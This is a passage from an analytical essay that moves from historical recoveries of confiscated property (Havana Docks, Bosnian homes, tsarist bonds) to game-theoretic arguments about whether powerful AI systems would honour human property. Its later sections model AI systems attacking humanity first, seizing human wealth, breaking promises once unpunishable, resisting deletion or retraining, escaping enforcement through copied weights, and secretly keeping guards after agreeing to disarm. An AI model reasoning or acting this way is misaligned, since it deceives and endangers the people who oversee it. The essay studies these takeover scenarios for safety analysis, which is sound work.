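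Havana Docks Corporation, an American company, had built piers in Havana and had the right to operate them until 2004. Cuba seized them in 1960, and the commission certified a loss of $9.2 million. Between 2016 and 2019, Carnival, Royal Caribbean, Norwegian and MSC brought nearly a million passengers to the piers. Havana Docks sued all four and, according to MarineLink (2026), won judgments totalling $440 million, about 48 times the certified loss. The total was so much larger because the court added decades of interest, tripled the damages and entered a separate judgment against each cruise line.

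An appeals court threw out the judgments because the company's right to the piers would have expired long before the ships came. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that using the confiscated docks was enough for liability, even though the concession would have ended in 2004, Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rules Against Cruise Lines in Cuba Dispute* (2026) reports. The law firm Skadden expects the ruling to help other Americans whose rights in Cuba had an end date, according to its note *Supreme Court’s Havana Docks Decision Takes Expansive View of Helms-Burton Liability* (2026).

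The ruling did not settle whether the cruise lines must pay, because the appeals court had not considered their remaining defences (Cruise Industry News, *U.S. Supreme Court Rules for Havana Docks Corporation Against Cruise Lines*, 2026). But if the judgments survive, the confiscated right will have brought in far more than the commission thought it was worth. What remains of a lost title can evidently be worth more than the original when a legislature decides to punish third parties.

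That value depends on a narrow set of circumstances. Cuba still controls the piers, and Havana Docks has a case because cruise lines with a great deal of property in the United States used them for three years. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Permits Claims Against Cruise Lines for Using Cuban Docks* reports that two justices worried the same reasoning might let Havana Docks sue the passengers. An American family with a claim to a Havana house where a Cuban family now lives has nobody comparable to sue. *Five (.08%) Of 5,913 Certified Claimants Have Since Permitted Filed Libertad Act Lawsuits* reports that only five certified claimants had sued by July 2020, just over a year after the suspension ended. They included ExxonMobil and a large sugar company, which could afford a long case.

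### Homes returned in Bosnia

Owners have occasionally recovered the property itself on a large scale. The Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 drove about 2.2 million people from their homes, roughly half the population. Local authorities declared many of the empty homes abandoned and assigned them to others, often families of their own ethnic group who had fled other areas. The Dayton peace agreement of December 1995 promised everyone the right to return and recover their property.

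For about four years, that promise achieved little. A commission with international members confirmed who had held each home before the war, but it could not evict anyone. The officials who could evict occupiers were often loyal to the parties that had driven the owners out. Many occupiers also had nowhere to go, because other people were living in their former homes.

At the end of 1997, the states overseeing the peace gave the High Representative, the foreign official in charge of carrying out the agreement, the power to impose laws and dismiss local officials. Under his pressure, Bosnia's two regional governments repealed the wartime laws on abandoned property in 1998. He imposed common rules for claims in October 1999 and removed 22 officials the next month, many for blocking returns. Foreign police monitors checked whether local police carried out evictions, and NATO-led troops made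 it hard to resist by force.

People filed a little over 200,000 claims for houses and flats. The international agencies that supervised the process counted about a fifth of the claims as completed by the end of 2000, and more than nine in ten by the end of 2003. The final figure was about 93%. Claimants included tenants of socially owned flats, who had held a right to live in them but had never owned them.

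The owners' documents and the peace agreement were the same in 1997 as in 2003, so the change came mainly from people who could make local officials act. Evictions also became easier as more took place, because occupiers who got their own homes back no longer needed someone else's. Syria's new authorities have had to attempt something similar, mostly with their own officials.

At a discount rate of 5% a year, an undamaged home returned after eight years is worth about two-thirds of its value at the time of the loss. This is an *R* of about 13.5 for a title worth 20, close to what Parisian bondholders had hoped for and more than seven times the Chinese outcome. Many families sold or exchanged the homes they recovered because they did not want to live under their former enemies, but they could at least sell a title that the police would enforce. The same result elsewhere would require foreign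 governments to keep soldiers and administrators in the country for years.

### Titles missing from the figures

These numbers all leave out people who did worse. A government negotiates for its own citizens, so the tsarist settlements included nothing for Russians, although Oosterlinck cites an estimate that they held about half of their government's debt in 1913. They had lent to the same borrower on the same terms, but the only state that could have taken up their claims was the one that had repudiated them. The American commission on Cuba also considered only property that Americans had lost, although Cubans had lost far more homes and farms.

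Many eligible owners dropped out during the wait. British citizens registered 38,000 claims against the Soviet government after the revolution. When Britain finally had money to distribute, it received 4,589 applications and accepted 3,677. Property claimants needed a claim registered between 1918 and 1951, according to Hansard (1987). By July 1989 officials had accepted 529 of the 2,596 property claims and dismissed 1,120, according to Hansard (1989), and missing information was holding up many others. Some owners had died without traceable heirs.

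Successful British claimants therefore received 55% of only the losses that the claims process accepted. Denza and Poulsen put the confiscated British property alone at about £200 million. The whole fund would have covered 31% of that, even if it had paid bondholders nothing.

Averages across settlements also exclude states that never settled. American claimants against China received about 41% of their principal, including the initial $1,000 payments. Adding the claims against Cuba, which has never settled, lowers the combined share to below 4%. In Bosnia, the 93% covers only claims that someone survived to file, mostly for buildings that were still standing.

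Some missing cases would raise the average. Owners in Mogadishu sold old deeds in private bargains that no official recorded, and French families sold tsarist bonds before the price collapsed. But each sale passed the risk to a buyer, whose loss may be missing too. Some owners have kept the paper even after their governments stopped helping. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 25016*, the deputy Didier Quentin said that 316,000 French people still held Russian bonds. In *Question écrite n° 25015*, his colleague Frédérique Massat cited three court rulings that the compensation had neither repaid the bonds nor ended their holders' ownership. The bonds are still valid property in France, but Russia does not pay them and France has promised not to demand payment.

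## Arguments about whether AI systems would uphold human property law

If AI systems became strong enough to take what humans own, human titles could end up like the tsarist bonds, still valid but with nobody both able and willing to honour them. No AI system has yet been in that position, so arguments about whether one would leave human property alone rely on game theory and historical comparisons. Writers who expect AI systems to leave it alone give different reasons, which would stop applying in different circumstances.

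### Trade instead of attack

Trade is one possible reason for AI systems to uphold human property law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) begins with present law, which treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. The paper considers a misaligned AI system that can plan and is roughly as capable as people, so it might win or lose a fight with humanity. The company has a reason to delete or retrain the system because it spends expensive computing power on things the company does not want, and the police would take the company's side. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and humans who realise this have a reason to strike even sooner.

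Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They treat all humans as one player and all AI systems as another, and they chose the payoffs only for illustration. The table gives the AI systems' payoff first and the humans' second.

| What the two sides do | Without rights for AI systems | With contract, property and tort rights |
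|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Only the AI systems attack | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only humans attack | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 / 3,000 | Over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

If the AI systems have no rights, they get 5,000 by attacking humans who leave them alone, and 3,000 by leaving the humans alone too. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking as well and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

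Threatening to punish the AI systems does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted does little better. It benefits the AI systems only at humans' expense, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it. It also works only with some payoffs, because AI systems would submit to human control only if that left them with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans would prefer control to leaving them alone only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not when it yields 3,999.

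Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm done to them). A system could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and a court would enforce the deal. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a winning attack. But the two sides can repeat the deal, whereas a winning attacker has nobody left to trade with. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, so trading is the better choice as long as the other side trades too.

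Humans and AI systems could not rely on a signed promise not to destroy each other. If the AI systems broke it, Salib and Goldstein note, there would be "no functioning courts left" and perhaps no humans to sue. In their model, courts enforce only small deals, and humans are safe because an attacker would lose the value of future deals.

The value of endless trade depends on how much the partners discount future deals. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if discounting is steep enough, no number of deals is enough. If a deal in the next round is worth a fraction *δ* of one now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. Even without discounting, a chance of more than 0.06% per round that trade will end for good would keep its value below 5,000. Partners who make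 a deal every day could therefore tolerate about a 20% chance each year that trade will end, but partners who make one a month could tolerate only about 0.7%. A war between rival AI systems could easily raise the risk above either figure.

Both sides would also have to repeat this comparison as circumstances change. Trade makes humans richer, which gives an AI system more to seize, and the system may become more likely to win. The table keeps the gain from attacking fixed at 5,000.

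Even if AI systems have rights, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. If future trade is worth 6,000, the AI systems should trade only if they think the chance of a human attack is below one half. If it is worth 5,100, that threshold falls to one in eleven. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help by showing that humans mean to trade. Law would then be a source of shared expectations, as it is in Hadfield and Weingast's account.

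There is some evidence from human conflicts that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But a 1999 review they cite found that studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by only about two to one. None of this research involved a party that could do without the other entirely.

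### When humans have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI system that can do everything better than people could still gain by hiring them, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She would lose $500 in fees by doing it herself, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal was finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips to look for primes.

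The reply depends on what the AI system is short of. People can live without specialised chips, so a system short of chips gains by hiring people. But people need energy to live, so a system short of energy would do better to carry out the repairs itself and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very capable system might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors and then be short of chips. They also concede that their argument fails for a system that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, or one that faced no shortages at all.

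Peace also need not preserve existing ownership. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

Suppose instead that the AI systems would win a war 95% of the time and that war would destroy only 5% of the world's resources. By fighting, the AI systems could expect to end up with about 90% of the resources, and humans with about 5%. A peaceful settlement would still be better for both, but only if it left the AI systems with at least 90%. If humans owned more than a tenth, they might sign some of it away under threat, much as Carlsberg sold its Russian brewery on terms set by the Russian state, and the property registers would show an orderly series of transfers.

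### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems would have reason to respect human property even if human work became worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends. He expects many AI systems to own property, with none strong enough to protect its holdings alone. If some of them took everything humans owned, the others would have to wonder whether they were next. Systems that expected to lose their earnings would also work and invest less, leaving less for everyone to buy. He cites the collapse of output under War Communism, although the civil war also contributed.

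A simple calculation shows how large the risk of later loss must be for the argument to hold. Suppose humans own a tenth of all wealth, and the AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each system becomes about 11% richer. If the seizure also adds a probability *q* that the system will later lose everything, the system gains on average only if (1 − *q*)/0.9 is greater than 1, or *q* is below 10%. More generally, the systems gain on average if the risk added by seizure is smaller than the share of wealth that humans hold.

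AI systems that seized human property might have their own seized next. This risk would protect humans better when they own little. If humans own 1% of everything, an added risk of just over 1% of losing everything later is enough to deter AI systems from seizing it. If humans own 95%, as they might when AI systems first acquire property, the systems would be deterred only if they were almost certain of losing everything later. Humans would then need some other protection, such as being useful or able to fight back. The calculation leaves out the losses from fighting, which would make seizure less attractive, and the delay before any later expropriation, which would make it more attractive.

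Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail:

- A single AI system dominates. It has nobody to fear, so it can take everything.
- AI systems become so good at coordinating that they can expropriate humans without endangering one another's property.
- AI systems agree on property rights for AIs only, so the seizure of human property sets no precedent against them.

He thinks the first is unlikely. It would probably require AI systems to improve their own software very quickly, and at the beginning of 2026 he put the chance of this at 5–10%, mainly because there would be no time to build new chips and the systems would have to generate all their own data. He also expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, because they are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He was describing the models of late 2025, and this reason weakens as the remaining gaps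 close.

On coordination, Assadi argues that AI systems would still have trouble verifying one another's strength and binding their future selves. He also points out that Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not take his ice cream. But the seller is protected by police and courts that are stronger than Amazon, so the comparison does not show what Amazon would do if it controlled them.

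An AI-only system of property seems the most serious of the three exceptions. A rule that humans may own nothing would not threaten any AI system, even an old or weak one, and anyone could tell who was covered. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a legal order could leave out a peasant whose help nobody needed. Assadi answers that obvious divisions between groups usually do not lead to war, and that coalitions could just as well include both humans and AI systems. He adds that denying AI systems rights would itself make the line between them and humans more important, much as slavery did with the line between slaves and free people.

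### Would the useful ones feel threatened?

Daniel Filan raised a related objection when he interviewed Assadi about the proposal on episode 48 of the podcast AXRP. His objection was that AI systems could draw the line between those who produce something and those who do not. Humans would then lose their property, while any system that was still working could reasonably think itself safe.

Assadi replied that working systems will not always be useful, because newer models will eventually replace them and they will then live on their savings, as humans do. A rule that the useless may lose their property would threaten every system that expects to become obsolete. The argument requires AI progress to continue after humans have stopped being useful, and obsolete systems to go on existing and to care about what they own. A system that only wanted to finish its current task would not mind losing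 its savings in twenty years.

Filan then considered systems that would never become obsolete. Suppose they do 60% of the work, weaker systems do 40%, and humans do none. Assadi thought the strong systems would still hesitate to expropriate humans, because the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages once their own savings looked unsafe. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could then take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker systems facing expropriation could wreck theirs first. Filan thought valuable computers might become much harder to break.

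Even if no AI system would gain by starting a seizure of property, one might start it by mistake or because it had unusual goals. Filan suggested, for illustration, that each system might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody. If a hundred systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%, and with five hundred it is 92%. Once one system had violated property law, the others would have less reason to uphold it. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AI systems might police one another to protect their own property.

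Human behaviour towards animals is also a problem for the argument. Very few people stop eating pigs for fear of setting a bad example for future AI systems. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AI systems will know that more capable ones are coming. He added that pigs do not respect human lives or property in return. This second point helps only if AI systems care about reciprocity for its own sake, since pigs that respected human property still could not punish people for failing to reciprocate.

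Assadi also argued that property rights would encourage companies to build aligned AI systems, which pursue the goals their makers intend. If a system owned its wages, the company could recover the cost of training it only by building one that chose to hand the money over. Filan objected that a company able to do this could probably make the system do anything else it wanted, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi answered that the values of later systems may drift, and that a working property system should be in place before they do.

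Assadi does not think his proposal would make AI safe. On AXRP he guessed that the risk of extinction or something similar would be roughly 5–10% with property rights, and perhaps twice that without them.

### Giving AI systems a stake

In the first post of the series *Classical Liberal AGI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that people who expect to live on shares or a state income in an automated economy are assuming that company law and taxation will survive. He thinks they will if AI systems do better inside the legal system than outside it. Humans begin with the chips, the capital and the physical labour that early systems would lack. A group of AI systems could build its own economy in a desert, but systems that leased human factories and bought human electricity would grow faster.

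Patel compares AI systems to working taxpayers. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20% of it to support old people. Few would voluntarily give a stranger that much, but paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving the country. At a tax rate of 99%, many would leave. He therefore wants humans to tax and regulate AI systems moderately and to honor contracts with them.

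The economist Robin Hanson made an earlier version of this case in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he mainly needs neighbours who will respect his property. Hanson thought humans could do well even among robots with strange values, provided the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected human property.

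But retirees have protections that humans might lack in a world run by AI systems. They can vote, they have children who work, and most workers expect to be old one day. The comparison also assumes an enforcer stronger than the taxpayer, since becoming an outlaw is unattractive because somebody would come to collect the tax. A reader commenting on Patel's post similarly argues that governments have needed human workers for as long as they have taxed them, and knows of few or no groups that kept political power after losing economic power.

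The more persuasive part of the argument is that AI systems may need some law of their own. Starting again would require them to agree on who owns every building and power line, and human registers already record this, which gives existing titles an initial advantage. But that would not stop the systems from later keeping the registers and removing the human owners from them.

### Promises to people who cannot check them

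In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should not expect gratitude or honour to protect them. They imagine an AI system that humans could still shut down, which offers to spend a good part of its future resources on human happiness if humans let it become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. They predict that it would break the promise once humans could no longer punish it.

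People often keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation helped our ancestors, and evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an ability to calculate when cheating was safe. They doubt that AI training would produce the same shortcut. A weaker AI system might sincerely mean to keep its word, but they compare its promise to one a person made at age four, which few people would feel bound by as adults.

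Even if an AI system could bind its future self, humans could not check that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense only if the chance that it works is above 80%. Every salesman says his car works, and one who can see that the buyer knows nothing about engines has every reason to offer a broken one. An AI system likewise gains nothing from being the kind that keeps promises to humans, because humans would make the same decision about a system that only claimed to be.

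Assadi argues that an AI system that robbed humans would make the AI systems it deals with nervous. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a salesman can be honest with mechanics and cheat everyone else, which suggests a reply. An AI system might likewise keep its word only to those able to inspect its reasoning. Other AI systems could then learn little about how it would treat them from how it treats humans.

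Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work have shown how such inspection could support cooperation in a simple setting, a one-off prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code beforehand. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Humans could not cooperate this way, because they cannot predict an AI system's decisions from its internal numbers.

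Assadi doubts that AI systems could inspect one another reliably, since neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that consist of them. He also discusses "treaty bots", AI systems that several parties build together to enforce an agreement, and notes that one party might hide a back door in the design. If he is right, AI systems would still have to judge one another by past behaviour, and a system that robbed humans would damage its reputation. If inspection works well, they could trust one another without human law.

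There is less disagreement about a single system with no rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares' prediction is about a superintelligent system that no longer fears retaliation, and Assadi agrees that property rights would not restrain a system without rivals. The question is harder to settle when several systems have similar strength, and the answer then depends mostly on what they can verify about each other.

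### Losing ground without a seizure

The AI researcher Beren, who blogs under his first name, argued in a May 2024 essay that human owners could lose most of their power even if every AI system respected every title. He compares humans to European landowners before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to gain the most from factories and railways, which needed a great deal of capital. Within a century or two they had at most a minor role, and in many countries this change happened peacefully.

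According to Beren, the most valuable assets were new ones, usually built by people who did not own land. He expects this to happen again with assets that do not exist yet. Buying a share of everything would in principle keep an investor from missing out on them, but an ordinary index fund tracks companies that are already large and listed. Most of the gains in a fast-changing economy go to newcomers, which can often grow by reinvesting their profits and have little need for outside shareholders.

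Small losses of share compound over repeated rounds of growth. Suppose each round creates so much wealth that earlier wealth hardly matters, and existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth. The original owners' share is then multiplied by 0.99 each round, because newcomers from earlier rounds now count as existing owners. After 69 rounds, the original owners' share has halved. Beren thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new wealth. If they captured exactly half, the original owners' share would be below 1% after seven rounds.

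The model includes only these losses, although human investors would sometimes gain by backing the right newcomer. But human owners who live on their capital would also fall behind through spending. If they spend 3% of their wealth each year while AI systems earn the same return and spend nothing, the ratio of human to AI wealth halves in roughly 23 years.

Beren also argues that ownership gives little control long before the owner's share becomes small. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders, who can mostly prevent only the worst abuses. If AI systems ran companies faster than people could follow, human shareholders might keep their legal title and a majority of the votes without understanding what they were voting on, and control would pass to the AI managers.

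A smaller share need not make anyone poor. Beren expects that people might live far better than they do today while owning a tiny share of the total, and he thinks their political power on Earth would outlast their economic power. This could satisfy someone who wants a pension, but not someone who wants humans to decide what happens to the world's resources. By the calculation above, a shrinking share would at least make seizure less tempting, but it would also reduce what humans could destroy or withhold to defend themselves.

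### Alaska

Both sides rely on cases in which a strong group could have taken a weaker group's property. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not expropriate the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska that the federal government does not own. The other states could change the constitution and would win a civil war. He gives some weight to affection for Alaskans, but thinks the main reason is that people elsewhere would no longer feel that their own property was safe.

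Other Americans, however, would gain little from taking Alaska's property. Divided equally among them, $1 trillion is about $3,000 each, and the property is well under 1% of the country's wealth. A very slight fear of being next would deter them. AI systems facing humans who still owned most of the world would have far more to gain. Alaskans also vote, serve in the army that would have to attack them, and closely resemble the people who would be deciding. Assadi said on the podcast that Alaska was a hypothetical case and that he was not offering it as evidence.

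### Treaties with Native Americans

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the treaties that European powers and their successors broke with Native American peoples. They argue that once a tribe could no longer resist, the stronger side faced no later consequences for breaking its word and so had no reason to keep it. They acknowledge that some treaties were mostly kept.

Assadi argues that breaking treaties with Native American tribes was irrational. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes such as the Cherokees to take up modern farming, which needed much less land, so that the United States could acquire the rest. Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy, partly from racism and partly because the government lacked the police to keep settlers out. Other tribes then had good reason not to negotiate, and Assadi thinks this made later wars more expensive.

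But Assadi told Filan that the policy he calls economically rational, as Jefferson imagined it, was a "semi-coerced sale" after which the tribes might have kept about a tenth of their land. An AI system that followed Jefferson's example would leave humans with only a small part of what they now own.

The US Supreme Court also sided with the Cherokees in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), holding that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But Georgia distributed Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery the same year, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokees to leave. Settlers kept buying, mortgaging and improving land, some of it taken from the Cherokees, because they understood that the seizure was aimed at Indians and didn't threaten their own deeds. This property system lasted, and it is close to the AI-only system that Assadi lists as an exception.

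The old treaties later regained some value in the courts of the country that had broken them. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

### British India

Both sides cite India. Assadi points out that the British did not confiscate all property there, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how the East India Company helped Mir Jafar, a commander in Bengal, become its ruler, and soon governed Bengal itself. The Company removed him in 1760, three years after installing him, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Bengal still had nawabs, as its rulers were called, long after they had stopped governing.

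Local rulers mostly survived because they were useful. Working through a prince whom people already obeyed was cheaper for the British than administering his state themselves. Assadi gives the same explanation for why Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and why the Mongols taxed Chinese farmers after considering killing them and turning the country into pasture. These examples support Salib and Goldstein's claim that a stronger party spares people who have something to offer, but they are weak evidence that it would spare owners with nothing to offer, which Assadi's argument requires.

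The ruler of Hyderabad, one of Assadi's examples, kept his state throughout British rule and lost it in 1948 to newly independent India. The bargain that had protected him was with the British, and the new government did not need it.

### Tasmania

Assadi accepts that the colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century was close to total expropriation, and that it may have been in the colonists' interest. He thinks AI systems and humans would be in a different position. In Tasmania the gap in technology was enormous from the first meeting, and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Humans and AI systems could share one for decades before the gap became that large. This is a good argument for integrating AI systems early, but it is little help in predicting what would happen once the gap had grown. The Cherokees were expropriated even though they had adopted farming, a written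 constitution and the use of American courts.

The historical record goes against Assadi's further claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial governor, persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to stop fighting and move to Flinders Island. In 1846 a group of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country freely under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. They never got the country back, although thousands of Tasmanians today descend from them or from other Aboriginal families. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had made their bargain while they could still fight, but they no longer could when they asked the other side to honour it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a deal with a young AI system to end the same way.

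## When legal services would stop giving control

An AI system that accepted legal services from humans would take the same kind of risk as the Aboriginal Tasmanians who agreed to move to Flinders Island. It would give something up at once, such as its own guards or a chance to attack, and then depend on humans to keep the bargain. In a contest between rival AI systems, humans might be unable to keep the bargain even if they wanted to.

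The outcome of a contest for control between humans and AI systems can only be inferred from what happened to human owners and from how banks, companies and power grids work today. That evidence suggests humans would lose most of their bargaining power while the courts were still open, because an AI system could compare relying on legal title with defending the asset on its own. In a simple example with invented numbers, it would choose its own guards once the title had roughly a one-in-ten chance of failing each year.

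### Who has to obey

A rival that wants an asset can replace the people who give the title holder control of it, get their cooperation through bribes, threats or forged orders, or use the asset without their help. The easiest method depends on the asset.

| Asset | Who has to act before a title gives control | A rival's easiest way round them |
|---|---|---|
| Bank balance | The bank, the payment system, and sellers who accept the money | Take over the bank's software |
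| Company shares | The share registrar, the directors and the managers | Persuade the managers on site |
| Land | Police or bailiffs | Occupy it with a stronger force |
| Data centre | Police, the holders of the passwords, and the power and network suppliers | Obtain the passwords, or cut the power |
| Chips | Police, and customs officers at the border | Carry them off |
| Power supply | The grid operator, or the fuel supplier for a private generator | Persuade the operator, or generate its own |
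| Copied model weights | Everyone with computers able to run them | Make another copy |

Money in a bank is useful to its owner only if banks follow the owner's instructions. In 2022 Western governments froze roughly $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad. Russia still owned the money, but banks would no longer move it, and nobody had to use force. A rival that controlled a bank's payment software could freeze an AI system's account within minutes.

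Control through shares depends on a longer chain of people. The registrar has to record the owner, the directors have to accept the owner's votes, and the managers have to follow the directors. Nexperia's Chinese managers stopped following the directors and kept control of the factories. If AI systems come to do most of the managing, a rival AI might not need to win over any managers, because copies of it could already be doing that job.

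Whoever occupies land can use it without much help from anyone. But nobody can move or hide land, so an enforcer who arrives years later can still return it to its owner. Thieves can load chips onto lorries, however, and chips age quickly. A Bosnian home returned undamaged after eight years was worth about two-thirds of its value at the time of the loss. If a chip's earnings fall by 30% a year as better chips appear, a chip returned after eight years would be worth about 4% of its value when lost.

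A data centre needs nearly all of these people at once. A rival that cannot capture the site can still make it useless by getting the grid operator to cut the power. A court might later award damages for breach of the supply contract, but by then the contest could be over. With gas generators on the site, the owner would depend on the gas supplier instead of the grid operator.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are the hardest of these assets to control through a title. A court can order a copy deleted, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Enforcers can reach only the computers that run the weights, so a title to weights is worth little unless enforcers also control most large collections of chips. This is awkward for humans, because an AI system may care more about its own weights than about any building. Owning its weights would stop a law-abiding company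 from deleting or retraining it, but wouldn't stop a rival from using a stolen copy.

### Five conditions

For any of these assets, a title gives control only while five conditions hold.

| Condition | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Enforcers obey the courts | Officers carry out most orders but delay those against one party |
| Enforcers can overcome the strongest party | Police and courts negotiate with that party instead of giving it orders |
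| All enforcers accept the same register | Careful buyers ask for papers from two offices |
| The asset is within the enforcers' reach | Owners move chips abroad, or copies of weights turn up elsewhere |
| The parties expect all this to outlast their deal | Leases get shorter, and sellers want payment in advance |

Human owners have run into each of these problems. A sheriff's posse deserted him at the Chabolla ranch in California, and elders in Mogadishu could not move a clan that had a stronger militia. Syrian offices rejected one another's papers. AerCap's aircraft were in Russia. Californian squatters refused leases from landowners because they hoped the owners' grants would fail.

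Humans would also need the courts to remain accountable to them. If one AI system captured the judges and the police, all five conditions might still hold, but humans would have nothing to sell.

For a long deal, the first condition to fail would probably be the parties' expectation that enforcement will last. An eviction today requires only that the other four conditions hold today, but the parties to a ten-year lease have to expect them to hold for ten years. If enforcement has a 10% chance of ending each year, it will outlast a one-month deal 99% of the time, a one-year deal 90% of the time and a ten-year deal 35% of the time. While bailiffs were still carrying out evictions, lenders might refuse titles as security, and AI systems might ask for chips and electricity now instead of promises.

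The tsarist bonds are evidence against this. Their price in Paris fell by only about a third after Russia repudiated them, so investors can evidently stay hopeful for too long. But an AI system would probably start to doubt sooner than the bondholders did, because they risked only money, whereas an AI system that gave up its guards could lose everything it needed to keep running.

Model weights are an exception, because they are beyond the enforcers' reach once a copy leaks. A secret takeover of the enforcers' software would be another, because the enforcers would stop obeying before anyone's expectations had changed.

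Courts could lose control of the strongest party even while the overall rate of compliance stayed high. If enforcers carry out 99% of court orders and the other 1% are all orders against the same AI system, that system is already beyond the law. A better test would be whether enforcers carry out an order that makes the strongest party give up something it wants to keep. The test is dangerous, though, because an open refusal would show everyone else that refusing works, as it did among the Californian miners who had been paying John Sutter.

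### A title or guards

Suppose a site yields 1 a year and an AI system discounts future income at 5% a year. If the system guards the site itself, it spends 0.3 a year and still faces a 5% chance each year of losing the site to a rival for good. The guarded site is then worth (1 − 0.3)/(0.05 + 0.05), or 7, by the formula used earlier for tsarist bonds.

Humans now offer the system a free legal title if it dismisses its guards. If the title has a chance *h* of failing each year and is worthless afterwards, the site is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*). This is more than 7 only while *h* is below about 9.3%. At that rate, the title has an even chance of failing within about seven years. Because guards also cost money and sometimes lose, the system can accept the offer even if it doesn't believe human courts will last very long.

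In practice humans would want something in return for the title. The most the system would pay each year is the fee that reduces the site's value to 7, which is 0.65 − 7*h*.

| Yearly chance that the title fails | Value of the site with a free title | Most the system would pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 14.3 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.30 |
| 9.3% | 7 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | Nothing, because it keeps its guards |

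Each extra percentage point of risk lowers the fee by 0.07. Humans have no bargaining power left at 9.3% risk, although the title alone still gives the site more than a third of the value it would have if it were perfectly safe.

The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the guards are. If the system could cut their yearly risk of failure from 5% to 1%, the guarded site would be worth 11.7, and the system would accept a title only if its yearly risk were below 3.6%. If the guards had a 20% risk, the guarded site would be worth 2.8, and the system would accept a title with a yearly risk of up to 31%. Legal services would therefore appeal least to strong systems, which are the ones humans would most need to restrain.

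The system might also keep both the title and the guards. It would then earn 0.7 a year while the title worked and have a guarded site worth 7 afterwards. The combination is worth (0.7 + 7*h*)/(0.05 + *h*). When *h* is 5%, this is 10.5, compared with 10 for the title alone and 7 for the guards alone.

With these numbers, holding both the title and guards is always better than having only guards, so a free title is always worth something to the system. But once *h* exceeds 9.3%, the system would no longer disarm in exchange for the title. Problems could start earlier, because holding both is better than holding the title alone once *h* exceeds 4.3%. Between 4.3% and 9.3%, the system would agree to dismiss its guards but would gain by secretly keeping them, so humans would have to be able to check that the guards were gone.

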